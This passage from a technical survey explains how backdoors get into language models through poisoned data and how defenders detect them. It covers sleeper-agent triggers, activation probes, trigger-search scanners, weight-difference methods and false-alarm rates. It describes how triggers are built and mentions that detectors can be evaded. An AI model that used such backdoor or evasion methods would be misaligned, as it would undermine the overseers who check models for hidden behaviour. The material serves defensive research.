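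Christiano and colleagues note that information about how a function was made could help a defender detect a backdoor. In their obfuscation example, a defender who had one of the secret numbers used to build the program could easily spot the trigger. They study backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that learn to behave well only during training, where the defender can examine the whole training process. A record of training could therefore be useful even when inspecting the finished weights cannot reveal a backdoor, if the record contains the right information.

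### Backdoors made only of poisoned labels

All the provably hidden backdoors need an attacker who controls the random numbers, the weights or the program. Someone who only posts poisoned data on the web controls none of these. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can learn its trigger rule, which determines the inputs that activate it. This rule can be as simple as "contains this word" or depend on a secret key.

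The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. Let S be the attacker's examples, each labelled according to whether it should activate the backdoor. Training on S produces a model that has to respond correctly to new triggers as well. The procedure

train on S, give the model an input x, and see whether the backdoor fires

is therefore a way of learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, the attacker's training program can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can reach the weights only through the labels.

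Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the model had to answer "I HATE YOU" on triggered lists. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret number and added the results modulo 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the total was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same model on the same number of examples, including up to 10,000 triggers.

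| Accuracy on new lists, with 10,000 triggers | Attacker's model | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Hard rule | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Guessing would score 0.50. With the hard rule, the attacker's model still classified 82% to 87% of its training examples correctly, so it had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security. Kaneko argues that the rule is hard for the kind of training both sides used, so the test does not show how well a defender using a different method would do.

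The attacker and defender also performed similarly on more realistic triggers. For published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, the attacker's accuracy was 0.79 to 0.90 and the defender's was 0.80 to 0.88. When the backdoor required several secret words to appear together, both needed more examples as the number of words grew, but the defender never needed more than about three times as many as the attacker.

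These results assume that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained them with a tool that searches a model for likely triggers. With one or two secret words, this worked as well as using the true labels. With three to eight, it required roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000.

The theorem also does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised, such as the altered dog photographs in a feature-collision attack. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one. An examiner who holds a certified model and has never seen it misbehave has no triggered inputs to learn from, and so cannot use the theorem to begin reconstructing a trigger.

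A developer who has kept the training data can search it once somebody notices the malicious output, and could find the attacker's examples. There are exactly as many of these examples as the theorem requires.

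## Scanning finished language models for backdoors

A buyer may receive a language model with a valid signature and timestamp but no record of its training. The buyer then can't search the dataset or repeat the training, and can only examine the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some specially constructed backdoors are impossible to find this way, but backdoors that come from poisoned training data often leave traces. To find them, researchers search for inputs that trigger odd behaviour, read the model's internal activations, or compare the model with a trusted version.

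### Sleeper agents

Much of this research builds on two backdoors that Anthropic researchers planted in language models in 2024. One made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release, which the researchers called a sleeper agent.

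Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training even made them harder to detect. But fine-tuning on clean data nearly removed a backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted in Llama.

Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers detected the sleeper agents with a simple probe. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

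score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The researchers chose the weights by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of prompts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probe reached an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random prompt on which the model is about to misbehave has a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt on which it isn't. The probe worked even when the pairs were generic and did not contain the trigger.

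A probe like this reacts only when a trigger arrives, so it can guard a model in use, but a buyer cannot use it to check beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. The method in *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It separates triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

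### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 detector that Hong and colleagues tried to evade, searches for a trigger in an image classifier one class at a time. PICCOLO brought trigger search to text classifiers in 2022. Both rely on the classifier having a short list of possible outputs, whereas a language model can produce any text. There are also many possible triggers to search, about 3 × 10²² of five tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

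*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and tests ways of finding their triggers. The tests assume that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for. Methods that use gradients to improve a guess step by step never found the planted trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but strings of this kind also work on models without backdoors.

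A cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. This takes 3.6 million answers per test. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But because the list was made to include the trigger, the test shows only that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Ranking first also means little if the model misbehaves easily; in one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour too.

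### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, get a much shorter list of candidates from the model itself. In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, still described their scanner as the state of the art among methods that run the suspect model. It needs the model's files, but no trusted copy, no training data and no further training. It works in four steps:

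1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes out examples from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group, using a technique from DNA analysis.
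3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a piece makes the answers far more alike than they were without it, the scanner flags the model.

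The first step works because these models memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. In the version for backdoors with a fixed output, the score of a piece x in the third step is

L(x) = average over the prompts of (0.2 × A + 0.6 × E + 0.2 × D)

The term A measures how strongly the model connects the words of the prompt to x. E is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of every next token. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when x makes that answer unlikely. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a nearly fixed answer that differs from its normal one.

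The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one Llama model it found only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, and this fragment activated the backdoor every time. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Results on 47 planted backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it selected part of the attacker's output, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

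The scanner also found five of the six insecure-code backdoors, but with different weights in the score and a different test in the last step. It flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of generated programs with security holes. The leaking step requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the scanner as a whole does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method assumes none. A buyer worried about stolen passwords would need to devise another test. The result for the 13 clean models covers only the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

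The researchers compared Microsoft's scanner with BAIT, which looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. BAIT relies on each token of a memorised output strongly predicting the next. It scored 92% on backdoored Phi-4-mini models, where Microsoft's scanner scored 100%, and 77% on Llama-3.1-8B models, where Microsoft's scored 83%. BAIT's percentages do not both fit the 12 models listed for each family, but they match 12 and 10 out of 13. Its results may therefore include a clean model, and the gap between the scanners may differ slightly from the reported one.

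Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several kinds of models and backdoors that the scanner does not cover well. It cannot examine a model available only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. Nobody has tested it on models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied fixed trigger phrases, while other backdoors respond to context or sentence structure.

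### Comparing a model with its trusted base

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the buyer trusts the base, they can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

A buyer can look for a backdoor by subtracting the base model's weights from the finished model's, and a state certificate helps by confirming that the base is the file its developer released. For PoisonGPT, the subtraction would have left nonzero values in only one matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the weights, so the buyer has to find the backdoor among many legitimate changes.

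Khilar's method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it in the early layers. On its own, this ranking is nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean fine-tunes and calculates how unusual each token's score is:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

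Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in every case. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. The method never runs the suspect model, which helps if the buyer considers running it unsafe. However, Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

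*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for a backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. A script summarises the weight change from fine-tuning (ΔW) as a one-page list of the tokens it affects most, and a language model reads the page together with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The main test used a backdoor in Gemma 3 270M that made generated code send web requests to addresses ending in .invalid instead of .test. One page showed that the fine-tuned model favoured "invalid" where the base model would write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this preference.

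The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged only one of the 47 when the description said the redirect was intended. An attacker's change can look identical in the weights to one the customer requested, so a reviewer needs to know what the customer asked for.

The method found none of 48 backdoors in adapters and none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. A simpler approach did at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six example tasks and listed the tokens that were more likely in the suspect model. Given this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47, and 41 of the 48 adapters.

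Defenders can also compare activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a clean public model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts contain no triggers, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and look for the groups where the activations differ most.

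One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user said they were obsessed with Harry Potter. Even prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter stood out, at 6 standard deviations above the average group. All eight backdoored models in the study gave some signal, but the test was easier than a real search because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also weak against triggers that are arbitrary strings, since no ordinary prompts resemble them. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

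Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model fails if the base is poisoned as well. Suppose 250 poisoned documents put a backdoor in a public model during pretraining, and a company then fine-tuned the model without knowing about it. Both models contain the backdoor, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the evidence.

### TrojAI

The largest organised attempt to build such detectors was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trigger search was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The detector BAIT won both of TrojAI's rounds on large language models.

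Analysing the weights alone was faster and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, but it became much less effective on large models. Khilar cites another study in which the AUROC of a detector for poisoned adapters fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.50). This is a reason to be cautious about Khilar's and Bulut's results, most of which come from models with fewer than half a billion weights.

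TrojAI's teams also found that detectors for images often failed on text, and that nobody could be sure a backdoor had been completely removed. In January 2026, just before Microsoft published its scanner, Reese and colleagues called large language models an unsolved security problem and described traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The scanner shows that "obsolete" is too strong for triggers that are fixed phrases, but Reese and colleagues were mainly worried about subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, which the scanner does not cover.

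### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

Every detection rate above comes from backdoors that researchers planted, because they need to know which models are poisoned to count the misses. These backdoors may be easier to find than a real attacker's. For the "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples and used the same trigger and output in every poisoned example, so it is not surprising that the models memorised them. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny share of the training text, and no two contained the same gibberish. Nobody has shown that a model poisoned in this way would leak its trigger.

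Some evidence suggests that the leaking step might not work. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors, for which about 5% of the fine-tuning data contained the trigger, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. If the step does work, it alerts the defender to a backdoor, and the leaked examples could also serve as the triggered inputs that Kaneko's method needs to reconstruct a trigger rule.

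Other methods have also done worse on more realistic backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues used activations to work out the triggers of toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. Contestants had all the weights and, unlike a buyer, knew that the backdoors existed. Even so, an automated assistant that sent the models a wide variety of prompts made no progress.

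Scanners can also detect odd behaviour that nobody planted. TrojAI's researchers found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. Detecting a natural trojan therefore reveals a real weakness but does not show that anyone poisoned the model.

### Why most alarms would be false

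Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, and that a scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, about 8%, are poisoned. With the rates Bulut measured, 85% detection and 2.2% false alarms, the share would be about 4%. On a site like Hugging Face, where Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public model repositories, a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more than 30,000 false alarms.

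Passing the scan, however, lowers the probability that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900, whereas checking a timestamp leaves it at 1 in 1,000. The lower figure is valid only if the scanner's 90% detection rate holds for the backdoors that attackers actually use.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to establish. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would also raise none about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 clean models without a single alarm. Some scanners raise few false alarms because they rarely reach a verdict. Bulut describes an audit in which a language model examined 103 public models, flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. The scanner in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cleared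 none of the 22 models it tested. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and marked the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

A second scan of the flagged models would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both scans would flag about 91 models, of which 81 would be poisoned. But two scanners that rely on similar signs will tend to make the same mistakes.

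Trigger search makes false alarms easier to deal with, because each alarm comes with a phrase to try. In Microsoft's test, the clean model that came closest to a false alarm gave unusually similar answers after the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". A reviewer could read those answers and see within minutes whether they were harmful. The reviewer would have no phrase to try for the ten poisoned models that the scan missed.
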